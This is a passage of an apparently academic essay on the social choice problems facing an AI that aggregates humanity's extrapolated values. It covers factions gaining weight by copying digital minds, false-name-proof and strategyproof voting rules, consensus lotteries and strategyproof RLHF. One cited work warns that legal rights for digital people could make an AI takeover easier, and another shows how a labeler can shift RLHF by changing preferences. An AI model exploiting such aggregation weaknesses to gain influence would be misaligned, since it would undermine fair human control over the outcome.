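Limiting each person's weight doesn't stop a faction from gaining weight by adding people. Suppose 80 million people, or 1% of a population of eight billion, want B, while everyone else wants A. To tie the other 7.92 billion in a majority vote, the faction needs about 7.84 billion new supporters. If these were all its own children, it would need 98 children per member, and every child would have to grow up wanting B.

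Humans multiply far too slowly for that. The world's population took 48 years to double, from four billion in 1974 to eight billion in 2022. The faction would have to grow to 99 times its size while the rest of the population stayed the same, which takes between six and seven doublings. Even if it doubled every twenty years, about as fast as the fastest-growing countries, it would need more than 130 years.

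Digital minds could multiply much faster. Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so population growth that takes humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. A copy of an adult mind is an adult from the start. If the faction's members were digital minds and each made one copy a year, they would be a majority within seven years, or within a week if they copied themselves daily. For this to work, they would need computers to run on, and the AI would have to include them in the extrapolation base.

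### What each new member is worth

Under majority rule, new members don't help a faction until there are enough of them to change the outcome. Under most of the other rules, every new member helps. For example, in the lottery that draws one person at random, a faction that doubles from 80 million to 160 million members raises its chance of winning from 1% to about 2%.

Miriam's believers are one person in a million, too few to keep the Moon empty under a range-normalised sum. They need to be one in a thousand, which they would reach by doubling their number ten times.

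Suppose one person wants A, another wants B, and the AI can choose any lottery between the two. If B has probability p, the product of their gains is p(1 − p), which Nash's rule maximizes by setting p to 1/2. Now suppose the person who wants B makes copies, so that n people want it. The product becomes p<sup>n</sup>(1 − p), which is largest when p is n/(n + 1). One copy raises B's chance to two-thirds, and nine copies raise it to ten-elevenths.

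The same formula applies if the n copies, counting the original, are dividing an island with one other person and everyone values every acre equally. Together the copies get n/(n + 1) of the island, but each gets only 1/(n + 1). A man who wanted land for himself would see his share fall from a half to an eleventh after making nine copies. Copying therefore suits people who want to advance a cause and don't mind which of them does it.

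The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gave a single risk-neutral order of monks so much land, resists this strategy when the copies all want the same outcome. It gives everyone the same fraction of their best result, so B's chance stays at one half however many people want B. A founder could get around this by varying the copies. If half of them care only about getting B with a red flag and the other half only about getting B with a blue one, the rule gives each version a one-third chance, so a founder who likes both has a two-thirds chance of getting what he wants.

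Copying also strengthens spoilers under the random-dictator baseline. Eight thousand spoilers among eight billion people needed a harm ratio of about a million to take everything. If they doubled their number ten times, they would need less than a thousand.

### Older ways to split a vote

Landowners in England used to multiply their votes by dividing their land. From 1430, a man could vote in county elections if he held freehold land worth forty shillings (£2) a year. A landowner with an estate worth £100 a year could create fifty votes by splitting it into fifty holdings and putting them in the names of friends and dependants. These men were known as "faggot voters", after an old word for someone hired to make up the numbers at a military muster. Parliament passed an act against the practice in 1711, but it continued into the nineteenth century.

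Quadratic funding, which some online communities use to share out a fund between projects, has a similar weakness. To favor projects with many supporters, the formula adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the total. The fund then pays the difference between that figure and what donors gave. A single donation of $100 counts as (√100)² = $100, but ten donations of $10 count as (10 × √10)² = $1,000. A donor who splits $100 over ten fake accounts can therefore take $900 from the fund.

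An AI that reads minds would not fall for either trick, because it would find only one landowner and one donor. Copied minds are harder to dismiss because each of the 7.84 billion new supporters would sincerely want B, so most people would want it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would entitle such a majority to political control, including control over property and welfare payments. Whether the faction has cheated depends on whether its copies deserve a say.

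### Do copies deserve a say?

Shulman and Bostrom propose that how a being came into existence should not affect its moral status. In their view, two beings that function the same way and have the same conscious experience matter equally, even if one grew up in a family and the other was made by copying.

Recent work on digital minds makes it hard to deny them any political voice. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a company-owned computer emulation of a human brain. She can't vote, own property or make contracts, and the company doesn't let her form political opinions in case they annoy customers. Her mind is much like an ordinary adult's, so she has a similar interest in shaping the rules she lives under. They conclude that shutting her out of politics plausibly wrongs her.

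Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI might not even need feelings to qualify. On the political philosopher John Rawls's account, a person is anyone with a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes life good. They think present AI systems lack these capacities, but designers could build ones that have them. However, they don't think such systems should receive human rights unchanged. "One person, one vote" assumes that people are easy to count, and it is unclear how many votes to give an agent that can split into copies and merge them again.

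Others worry more about who would control the votes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that if companies could vote, the people who run them would have several votes each. So would people who owned digital minds that did what they wanted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could give them more legitimate power and so make an AI takeover easier.

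The public may be reluctant too. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 experts, about 50 of whom answered the questions on public opinion. Their median forecasts were that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens will believe such minds exist and 50% will want to protect them from harm, but only 30% will want to give them further civil rights. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen American states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance.

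Equal moral status doesn't guarantee an equal vote. Children matter as much as adults but can't vote. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman say that two beings of equal status may deserve different treatment, for instance because one kind is much easier to copy. But ease of copying is a reason to give copies less power only if no milder remedy would work.

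### Rules that ignore duplicates

One remedy would be what economists and computer scientists call a false-name-proof rule, under which extra identities never help. They developed the idea for the internet, where one person can open many accounts, but it also applies to copies, because a rule gives the same result whether a thousand votes for B come from fake accounts or sincere copies. Similarly, it made no difference whether Ben lied about chocolate or came to dislike it.

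Unfortunately, such rules can hardly take into account how many voters share the same preferences. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) requires only that nobody gain by casting the same vote twice and that nobody gain by staying at home. Suppose we add an exact copy of one voter. By the first requirement, that voter likes the result without the copy at least as much as the result with it. By the second, the copy likes the result with the copy at least as much as the result without it. Since they have the same preferences and are never indifferent between two options, the two results must be the same.

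Repeating this step removes every duplicate. Ninety-nine votes for A and one for B must therefore give the same result as one vote for each, and a rule that treats A and B alike can then choose between them only by chance. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) describes the best such rule for two options. If every vote goes to the same option, that option wins. Otherwise a coin toss decides, even if the vote is a hundred to one.

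Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved that with more options, every rule of this kind that treats all options alike works as follows. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree.

Suppose everyone ranks a hundred options the same way. Even the version that never picks a single option at random would choose the best one only 2% of the time, because the best one is in the pair only that often. If one person in eight billion prefers hell to everything else, hell has a 1% chance of being chosen. Nobody would want an AI to use such a rule, even though it gives factions no reason to make copies.

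A rule can avoid this result by treating some options differently. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe earlier work on choosing any combination from a list of separate projects, when each person's view of one project doesn't depend on the others. A project can require either one supporter or everybody's support, and copies don't affect either requirement. If building on the Moon required everybody's support, Miriam could block it alone. The designers would have to decide which projects should be easy to approve and which should be almost impossible.

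### When copies cost something

The rules become more useful if adding a vote is expensive. Wagman and Conitzer set the value of winning at 1 and the cost of each extra vote at c. Their best rule starts with a 50% chance for each option and adds c to an option's chance for every vote by which it leads, up to 100%. An option that gets every vote still wins outright. If c is 0.15, a lead of five votes to two gives a 95% chance. An extra vote raises a person's chance of winning by at most c, which is what the vote costs, so nobody gains by adding one.

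This works well in a large population. If 99% of eight billion people want A, A leads by 7.84 billion votes and is certain to win as long as a copy costs at least one sixteen-billionth of what winning is worth.

But members of a faction act together. Suppose the vote is two against two and c is still 0.15. If both supporters of A add a copy, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.3 and loses 0.15. To prevent this, the rule has to respond less to each vote as the number of people who could share the loss grows. A lead of five to two then gives only a 66% chance.

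In a population of billions, this version is barely better than a coin toss. For the 99% to be sure of winning, each copy would have to cost more than a tenth of what winning is worth to one person. If a copy cost a thousandth of that value, A's chance of winning would be 50.5%. Wagman and Conitzer also found that in very large groups, the rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time when c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of favoring A.

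Copies might cost nothing in the long run. Shulman and Bostrom expect people to keep building hardware for digital minds as long as the minds' work pays for it. A faction whose copies had jobs could profit from its own growth.

Checking identities would not help much either. In another 2007 paper, Conitzer proposed checking only some of the identities behind the votes, as a compromise between checking everyone and relying on a false-name-proof rule. This can catch one person with ten accounts, but ten copies of a mind would all pass.

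### Whom to count, and from when

Instead of changing the rule, the designers could restrict who is in the extrapolation base. Arbital defends Yudkowsky's choice to include only people now alive. It would leave out other mammals because human volitions will protect them if humans ought to care about them, whereas the animals' own extrapolated wishes might be horrifying. It would leave out the dead for a similar reason, and because they can't object. It would include babies, uncontacted tribes and other people with no power because they will have to live in the future that the AI creates.

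A designer could leave out copies on the same grounds, trusting the living to look after them. But Arbital notes that this reasoning could also justify counting only the people who built the AI. It replies that other living people would be angry, whereas animals and the dead can't withdraw their support. Digital minds could be angry too, so this reply would fail once there were enough of them to cause trouble.

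Arbital also argues that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an obvious choice that people can settle on without negotiating. The anonymous commenter who pointed out that people have preferences about the world as a whole disagrees, arguing that no choice is so obvious that the others have to give way. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive, Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes the AI could extrapolate, and Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations.

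The commenter adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, it might be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

Each of these bases could also be gamed in its own way. Under Bob's, a faction could breed or build creatures that share its wishes. Under Carol's, people could increase their weight by getting richer, and under Evelyn's, by making large numbers of descendants more likely. Nobody can add people to the past, so Dennis's base is safe from copying, but the AI would have to reconstruct the values of people who left almost no trace.

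The base also needs a cutoff date. If the AI counts everyone alive when it starts work, factions can gain weight until then by having children or killing rivals. If the designers announced a future date, factions could do the same until that date. A date that has already passed when it is announced would prevent anyone from adding people to the base by birth or copying. To remove the reward for killing as well, the AI would have to keep counting people who died after that date.

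A past cutoff date would exclude many people who have done nothing wrong. Half the world's population is under about 31, so if the AI started work 31 years after the cutoff, it would ignore the values of roughly half of humanity. Their parents and grandparents would probably want the AI to treat them well, but might not want to let them live differently. Emma would also have no say if OpenMind had created her a week after the cutoff.

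Counting only the people alive on a set date would also preserve the results of earlier violence. Baum notes that genocide has left the values of Indigenous peoples underrepresented in any count of the living. The designers could choose an earlier date to correct this, but they would then be choosing which past wrongs to undo.

### One vote shared among copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions so that elections weren't won by whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, people who made copies might have to share their own vote with them. If someone who wants B makes nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote, and B would gain nothing in a majority vote, a lottery or a sum. Under Nash's rule, the AI would raise each of their gains to the power of 1/10 before multiplying, which brings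 B's chance back from ten-elevenths to a half.

Vote-sharing removes the reward for copying without anyone having to judge the faction's motives or what its copies want. It also gives every copy some say, but it becomes less fair as the copies grow apart. Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, imagines Shriya, an AI person who starts up a backup of herself while she is still alive. One Shriya keeps working as a scientist and the other stays at home with their baby. Twenty years later, they might disagree about almost everything. Each would still have half a vote, although they would be as different as most sisters.

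The AI could give each copy a full vote once the copies had become different enough. A faction would then try to make its copies differ in things that didn't affect its cause, such as their jobs, friends and taste in music.

Giving less weight to anyone whose values closely resemble other people's would penalize two monks who reached the same belief independently, and it would miss copies with different hobbies, though it might seem simpler than considering ancestry. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a 2026 paper on judging how much independent information there is in reports from many AI agents, explains why a similar approach fails for evidence. Identical reports can come from separate observations, while reports that look very different can be reworded versions of the same one.

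Vote-sharing also creates a new way to attack opponents. Suppose a rival steals a recording of Shriya's mind, makes 999 copies and alters them to support his cause. If all the Shriyas share her vote, she keeps a thousandth of it and he gains the rest. Shulman and Bostrom's version avoids this by making whoever creates the copies share their own vote with them. But the creator might be a company, which has no vote to share, or someone who gives up a single vote to make a billion allies for a friend. The friend would gain very little, because each ally would have only a billionth of a vote. But any ally who turned out to want something else would also have almost no say.

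Newly designed minds raise the same difficulty, because they have no original whose vote they could share. If they got full votes, factions would design minds instead of copying them. If they had to share the designer's vote, a mind just like Emma's might count for almost nothing because of how it was created.

The designers could treat everyone alike by making human parents share their votes too. A couple with four children would then split two votes six ways, giving each family member a third of a vote. In a family with one child, each member would have two-thirds of a vote. This would remove any advantage from having large families, but people with more siblings would have less say for the rest of their lives. After several generations, a person's vote would depend mostly on how many children their ancestors had.

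Another option is to fix the total weight of humans and the total weight of digital minds in advance. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether the two groups might live under separate constitutions, and Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar compromise over resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that even if digital minds got 99.99% of a vastly richer world, ordinary humans might consider the remaining 0.01% over 90% as good as having everything. Fixed totals would prevent digital minds from gaining weight over humans by multiplying, but one digital faction could still gain weight over another that way.

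### Limiting who makes new minds

Bostrom and Shulman say that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either regulate the creation of minds or change the principle of one person, one vote. Shulman and Bostrom think that humans would accept limits on their own reproduction if they could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Parents might have to pay a deposit to cover each child's needs, or apply for one of a fixed number of permits.

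Mild limits would not be enough to stop a faction from gaining weight by copying itself. Schwitzgebel imagines a billionaire, Robo-Elon, who makes a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for an election. A seven-year waiting period, typical for immigrants seeking citizenship, would only delay the problem by a few elections. If each AI person could make one copy a year, their numbers could grow a thousandfold in a decade. If Miriam's believers were digital minds, that growth would be enough for them to win the Moon under a range-normalised sum.

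Schwitzgebel suggests designing AI people whose reproduction is as slow and expensive as humans'. This would preserve equal votes and slow every faction to about the 130 years that humans would need. But anyone who secretly made minds that reproduce faster would gain a large advantage. Bostrom and Shulman accept that governing digital minds would require monitoring any hardware that could run them, including privately owned computers.

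The limits also need a penalty for violations. Bostrom and Shulman suggest reducing the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, which would remove the reason to make them. This treats minds differently because of their origin, and it punishes the copies for something their maker did. Bostrom and Shulman defend it as a practical exception that doesn't deny the copies' equal moral status. The AI could still protect the copies from harm and count their welfare, and it might give them one vote to share instead of none.

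This defence is reasonable if the copies are nearly identical and someone made them to win. It is weaker for a copy who has lived independently for thirty years and didn't know that her creation was illegal. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which copies are illegal. Baum's list of ways to manipulate an AI's values includes designing it to count only the designer's allies, and a government could do this by issuing permits to its supporters and treating its opponents' copies as contraband.

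## Which votes and lotteries remove the reward for changing one's preferences?

Once the designers decide whom to count, they can look for a fallback rule under which nobody gains by changing their preferences. Adopting a preference affects the result exactly as falsely claiming to hold it would, so theorems about honest voting show which rules qualify. Very few do, and each is hard to accept for some other reason.

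### Three options are harder than two

In a majority vote between two options, a voter who switches sides can only help the option he likes less. This is no longer true with three options. Suppose a hundred people must choose between putting a telescope on the Moon, building a city there and leaving it empty. From best to worst, thirty rank the options telescope, city, empty; forty-five rank them city, telescope, empty; and twenty-five rank them empty, telescope, city.

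The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. The telescope gets 130 points, the city 120 and the empty Moon 50. If the forty-five come to like the telescope least, its score falls to 85 and the empty Moon's rises to 95, so the city wins because it still has 120. These figures come from *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses them to show what a group can gain by lying.

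In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that choose a winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets his favorite.

One proof starts by showing that if x wins under a strategyproof rule, x must still win after somebody changes his ranking without moving x below anything it was above. If y won instead, either he originally preferred y to x and gained by changing, or he still prefers x to y and would gain by changing back.

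A group is decisive if it can stop any option from winning when all its members prefer some other option to it, whatever everyone else wants. The whole population is decisive. Suppose we split a decisive group into two parts. The first part ranks x over y over z, the second ranks z over x over y, and everyone outside the group ranks y over z over x. This is the cycle from Condorcet's paradox. Option y can't win, because the whole decisive group prefers x to it. If x wins, z has lost even though only the first part preferred x to z. If z wins, y has lost even though only the second part preferred z to y. Further steps like these show that the part that got its way is decisive by itself. Repeated splitting ends with a single decisive person, who is the dictator.

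### Drawing one ballot

In 1977, Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule that may use chance is a mixture of rules in which only one person's ranking matters and rules in which only two fixed options can ever win. If there are at least three options and the designers also require that an option everybody ranks first always wins, they have to draw one person's ballot at random and choose that person's favorite option. They can give people different chances of being drawn, but must fix those chances in advance.

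The proof relies on what happens when a woman swaps the third and fourth options in her ranking. The swap leaves the set of her top two and the set of her top four unchanged, so it can't alter her chance of getting an option from either set. If it did, and she cared only about getting an option from that set, she would gain by swapping or by swapping back. The same holds for every other cut-off in her ranking except the top three, so the swap can only move probability between the two options she swapped.

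Gibbard then showed that the amount it moves is the sum of two parts. One depends only on the rest of her own ranking and produces the rules that follow a single person. The other depends only on how other people order the two options and produces the rules with two possible winners. The designers' extra requirement excludes the two-winner rules because they can't choose a third option even when everybody prefers it.

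Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that the random ballot is still the only possibility when a rule can use the strength of preferences as well as their order, so knowing how strongly people feel does not give an AI any other option.

The random ballot is strategyproof because a person's preferences matter only if the AI draws that person, who then gets his favorite outcome. Ben would gain nothing by learning to hate chocolate. Bob, who wants only one exact outcome, would have the same chance of being drawn as anybody else.

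But if one person in a hundred votes for catastrophe, there is a 1% chance that the AI will cause one, because this draw is real, unlike the imaginary one in the moral parliament. Spoilers get no concessions unless people make deals beforehand, but everybody runs the risk. If the AI drew a new ballot for each of a hundred decisions, any of which could be catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. Drawing only once keeps the chance at 1% but lets one randomly chosen person decide the whole future.

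### What a bare majority can do

Designers who can't accept that risk might want a rule under which a tiny minority never wins. Many voting theorists favor rules that meet the Condorcet criterion, under which an option must win if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. The telescope is such an option, since it beats the city 55 to 45 and the empty Moon 75 to 25.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* applies the criterion to a powerful AI. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That outcome beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so any AI that meets the criterion must bring it about, no matter how strongly either group feels.

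Human elections rarely end this way because a majority that barely cares about persecuting its neighbors won't risk a civil war over it, and because constitutions limit what the winners can do. A superintelligent AI could carry out the persecution at no risk to the people who wanted it. Voters' restraint in ordinary politics is therefore weak evidence of what their extrapolated volitions would lead an AI to do.

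A rule can't meet the Condorcet criterion and also give every group a chance of winning in proportion to its size. If two options have 51% and 49% support, the criterion requires that the first always win, while proportionality requires that the second have some chance. Designers have to decide whether they are more afraid of a bare majority always getting its way or of a group of 1% sometimes getting its way.

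Majority rule works well on questions with a single scale. Suppose five people want to keep 0%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 100% of the Moon empty, and each prefers results closer to their own figure. The middle figure, 20%, beats every other in a majority vote. If the AI took the average instead, it would choose 38%, and the person who wants 60% could raise this to 46% by coming to want 100%. The same change would leave the middle figure at 20%. But most choices about the future of humanity involve more than one scale.

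### Consensus first, a lottery second

The random ballot also misses good compromises. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) describes ten people, of whom six favor A and four favor B, while all of them like a third option, C, almost as much as their favorite. If C is worth 0.9 to everyone, and each side's favorite is worth 1 to its supporters and 0 to the others, a random ballot has an expected value of 0.6 for the six and 0.4 for the four. It never picks C, because C is nobody's first choice.

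In their method, each person fills in two ballots. If everybody names the same option on the first, that option wins. Otherwise, the AI draws one of the second ballots and follows it. As in the moral parliament, the six accept C because the fallback is a lottery. They would block C if the fallback were a majority vote.

Nobody has a reason to misstate their favorite on the second ballot. Heitzig and Simmons also prove that agreement on a compromise such as C is stable if everyone prefers C to the lottery and no other outcome would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. No group of any size can then help one of its members by voting differently without hurting another member.

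This proof assumes that preferences are fixed, so someone could still gain by changing his own. Suppose there are two compromises, C, which is worth 0.9 to each of the six and 0.5 to each of the four, and D, which is worth 0.65 to each of the six and 0.8 to each of the four. Everybody prefers both to the lottery. If even one of the six comes to value D at only 0.55, he will prefer the lottery to D, and C will be the only compromise left. One of the four could retaliate by coming to value C at less than 0.4, and then all ten would be left with the lottery.

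A spoiler could do far more damage. One person among eight billion can prevent a consensus, and any group can secure a chance of winning equal to its share of the population, so 1% of people could insist on a 1% chance of hell. They could also bargain for a lesser punishment. Their leverage would be the same as under the random-dictator baseline, except that here the AI will actually draw a ballot if negotiations fail.

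Two later methods prevent a single objector from ruining a compromise for everyone else. *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, by Heitzig and Simmons, calls the first the Nash Lottery. People rate each option, and the method picks the lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's expected ratings, as Nash's bargaining rule would. If 1% of people give only hell a rating above zero and everyone else rates hell at zero, hell gets a 1% chance.

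The second is called MaxParC, for "maximal partial consensus". People rate options from 0 to 100, and a rating of 30 means "I approve of this if fewer than 30% of people don't." The AI works out who approves of what and draws one person at random. It then picks the option with the most approval overall from those that person approves of. If there is at least one option that everybody rates above zero, one such option is certain to win. If 1% of people are spoilers who approve only of hell, everyone else can still approve of C by rating it above 1, which gives C a 99% chance and hell 1%.

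Here too, the spoilers could give a lesser punishment a rating above zero. If the others dreaded hell enough, they would do the same, and that punishment would win for certain. Heitzig and Simmons intend the lottery as a threat against people who won't compromise, but the threat is strongest for the people with the most to lose.

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) reports simulations of over 2.5 million group decisions. Heitzig and Simmons scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for the least-liked option to 100% for the favorite. Average satisfaction was about 67% under four common majority methods, 61% under MaxParC and the Nash Lottery, and 57% under the random ballot. Protecting minorities therefore lowered average satisfaction modestly, but these were simulated voters with everyday disagreements. They recommend chance-based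 methods mainly for frequent, low-stakes decisions, where luck evens out over time. They note that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household, and choosing an AI to run the future is more like that decision than a frequent, low-stakes one.

### Combining preferences in AI training

AI developers already combine many people's preferences on a smaller scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare pairs of responses, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Kim and colleagues note that RLHF amounts to a Borda count if training makes the model always give the highest-scoring response. Such a model would therefore choose to build the city on the Moon once the forty-five had changed their minds about the telescope.

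A single labeler can also gain by changing their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two labelers and two responses that differ on two features, say warmth and accuracy. The first labeler values only warmth and the second only accuracy. Response a scores 0.5 on each feature, and response b scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on accuracy. A method that maximizes total value picks response a, which totals 1 to b's 0.75. If the first labeler came to dislike accuracy as much as the second likes it, their views on accuracy would cancel out and b would win by 0.75 to 0.5.

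Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value to the labelers. Suppose each of ten labelers has a favorite response worth 1 to that labeler and nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. The random ballot would produce a total of 1, and the compromise would produce 9.9. With eight billion people, the guarantee would be practically worthless, though this is the worst case.

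Their own method avoids the limit by making an extra assumption. It estimates how much each labeler cares about each feature, takes the median for each feature instead of the average, and allows for estimation errors by planning for the worst plausible case. A labeler who already cares more about warmth than the median labeler can't raise the median by caring even more. A small incentive remains because the estimates are imperfect, but the upper bound on what a labeler can gain halves whenever the number of comparisons quadruples.

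The method assumes that the AI can adjust every feature independently, which is false if, for example, a more detailed response has to be longer. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so the method approaches the best total as the number of labelers grows only if the median is close to the average. If sixty people mildly prefer A, ten strongly prefer B and thirty don't care, choosing by the median gives A even if B would produce the larger total.

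Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also restrict what people can want, by assuming that each person's welfare is a sum over many separate decisions. Gibbard's 1977 theorem doesn't apply to such preferences, so the random ballot is no longer the only choice. The AI can hold a separate vote on every decision, and the method is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. A random ballot on each decision is one example. They prove that a single model that varies its answers can match, as closely as anyone likes, the average welfare this would give each person.

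In the worst case, a random ballot can lose nearly all of total welfare, because a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. To measure the loss in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared a random ballot with the rule that maximizes total welfare, using real people's choices about which patient should get a kidney, which recipient should get donated food, which AI response is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem.

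| Choices about | Welfare lost under a random ballot | Average majority | Choices their model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 83 to 17 | 88% |
| AI responses | 26.0% | 80 to 20 | 75% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 76 to 24 | 80% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 71 to 29 | 60% |

The random ballot lost more welfare when people disagreed more. The trolley figure is the least reliable, because the model of people's preferences predicted their other choices only slightly better than chance, and some of the apparent disagreement may be noise. The food data came from only 19 people. All four percentages also depend on a common scale, which Wojtowicz and colleagues get from how consistently each person chose.

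They also show that ordinary RLHF rewards people for feeling more strongly. Someone with a slight preference for one response might pick it 60% of the time, while someone with a strong preference would nearly always pick it. A model trained to match these frequencies gives the second person more influence. Anyone could therefore gain influence by feeling more strongly, however strong their preference already is.

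### A limit on what one group can gain

Kim and colleagues don't try to remove the reward completely. Their method compares each option with each rival in turn, finds the smallest share of people who prefer the option, and makes its chance of winning proportional to that share. On the Moon, the smallest shares are 55% for the telescope, 45% for the city and 25% for leaving it empty, so their chances are 44%, 36% and 20%. If the forty-five who favor the city come to like the telescope least, the telescope's share falls to 30% and the city's chance rises from 36% to 45%. Under the Borda count, the same change took the city from certain defeat to certain victory.

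They prove a general limit. Suppose a group makes up a share w of the population, and its favorite's smallest share is u. However its members change the rest of their rankings, their favorite's chance can't exceed

u / (u + 1 − w)

Suppose spoilers make up 1% of the population and nobody else prefers their hell to any other option. Then u and w are both 0.01, and the limit is 1%. The limit is higher for an option that many outsiders rank second. If 60% of people prefer a group's favorite to each of its rivals, but only 10% rank it first, the limit is 40%. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, manipulation by a single group raised its favorite's chance by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF, and by less than 0.1 points under one version of the new method.

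The random ballot would do better still, giving the city 45% before and after the change. Kim and colleagues can't use it because they have only pairwise comparisons, which don't show how many people rank each option first. An AI that could read volitions could count those first choices.

### When groups trade

A strategyproof rule protects against one person at a time changing their preferences. This is enough against a sect whose members all share the founder's aims, but groups with different aims can exchange favors.

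Under the random ballot, this can be harmless. Suppose that, among the ten people choosing between A, B and C, one supporter of A and one supporter of B come to like C best. The chances become 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. By their original tastes, the first person's expected value rises from 0.6 to 0.68 and the second's from 0.4 to 0.48. Each of the other eight also gains 0.08.

Separate votes on separate decisions allow a more harmful trade. Suppose three equal groups vote on two projects. A dam is worth 5 to the farmers, -1 to the monks and -6 to the sailors. A monastery is worth 5 to the monks, -1 to the farmers and -6 to the sailors. Each project loses by two groups to one. If the farmers raise their children to want the monastery too, and the monks raise theirs to want the dam too, both projects pass. By their parents' standards, the farmers and the monks each gain 4, while the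 sailors lose 12. The rule guarantees that no group gains by changing its preferences alone, and that held here, but it didn't protect the sailors from two groups changing together. The median method has the same weakness, and so does a random ballot on each decision, where the trade would raise each project's chance from one in three to two in three.

Kim and colleagues' limit covers a single group whose members share a favorite. If a second group adopts that favorite, w rises, and so does the limit.

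Majority rule resists such trades better when one option beats all the others both before and after the change. Suppose x was the winner and a group's change of preferences makes y the winner. Members who gain from this must have already preferred y to x, so their changes gave y no new votes against x. At least one member must therefore have switched from preferring x to preferring y, and the result is worse for him by his original preferences.

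A group can get round this by creating a cycle. When the forty-five supporters of the city come to like the telescope least, the empty Moon beats the telescope by 70 to 30, the telescope still beats the city by 55 to 45, and the city still beats the empty Moon by 75 to 25. No option now beats both of the others, so the AI needs a further rule. A common one picks the option whose worst defeat is the narrowest, which is the city.

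## Can harmful or cultivated values be left out?

Designers could exclude some preferences instead of looking for a rule that can safely combine all of them. The economist John Harsanyi proposed doing this under utilitarianism, the theory that the best policy is the one with the highest total utility. He would add up what people would want if they had all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, which is close to their extrapolated volitions. Some people might still want others to suffer, so he would also exclude any preference that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

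*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) explains why Harsanyi excludes hostile preferences. Utilitarians take other people's wishes into account because they wish everyone well, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. A sadist still belongs to the moral community, and his wishes for food and company count like anyone else's, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded.

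*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) starts from a similar worry. If we look only at amounts of utility, we can't tell the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging a sadist. Goodin would "launder" people's preferences, ignoring the harmful ones, before adding them up. Rights, by contrast, rule out certain results but leave the preferences alone. If designers only took hell off the list of options, fanatics would still push for the worst punishment left on it. If the AI ignored the fanatics' hatred, that hatred wouldn't affect any decision.

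### What else the filter removes

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought utilitarians could do without such a filter, because no real persecutors want persecution badly enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang replies that even weak desires can outweigh that suffering if there are enough persecutors. Suppose each member of a minority of 100,000 would lose 9 units by being driven out, and each member of the majority would gain 1. A majority of a million would make expulsion the better policy, by 1,000,000 units to 900,000. If the AI counted the majority's pleasure at a tenth of its strength, a majority of just over nine million would be enough. The AI therefore has to ignore this pleasure completely.

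Dworkin would count what people want for themselves and ignore what they want for others, because otherwise a person's prospects depend on how much other people like him. This excludes kind wishes as well as malicious ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that it undercounts people who care about others, since part of what matters to them is ignored.

Dworkin's line would be disastrous for CEV because it excludes wishes about others, and Yudkowsky relies on such wishes to protect animals. It would also exclude the wishes of the 20% who are horrified by the torture of newly created minds. Harsanyi's narrower filter keeps both wishes, but it also keeps Miriam's wish for an empty Moon, because she bears nobody any ill will. Under this filter, her parents would gain nothing by teaching her to hate unbelievers, but they could still gain by teaching her to care only about the Moon.

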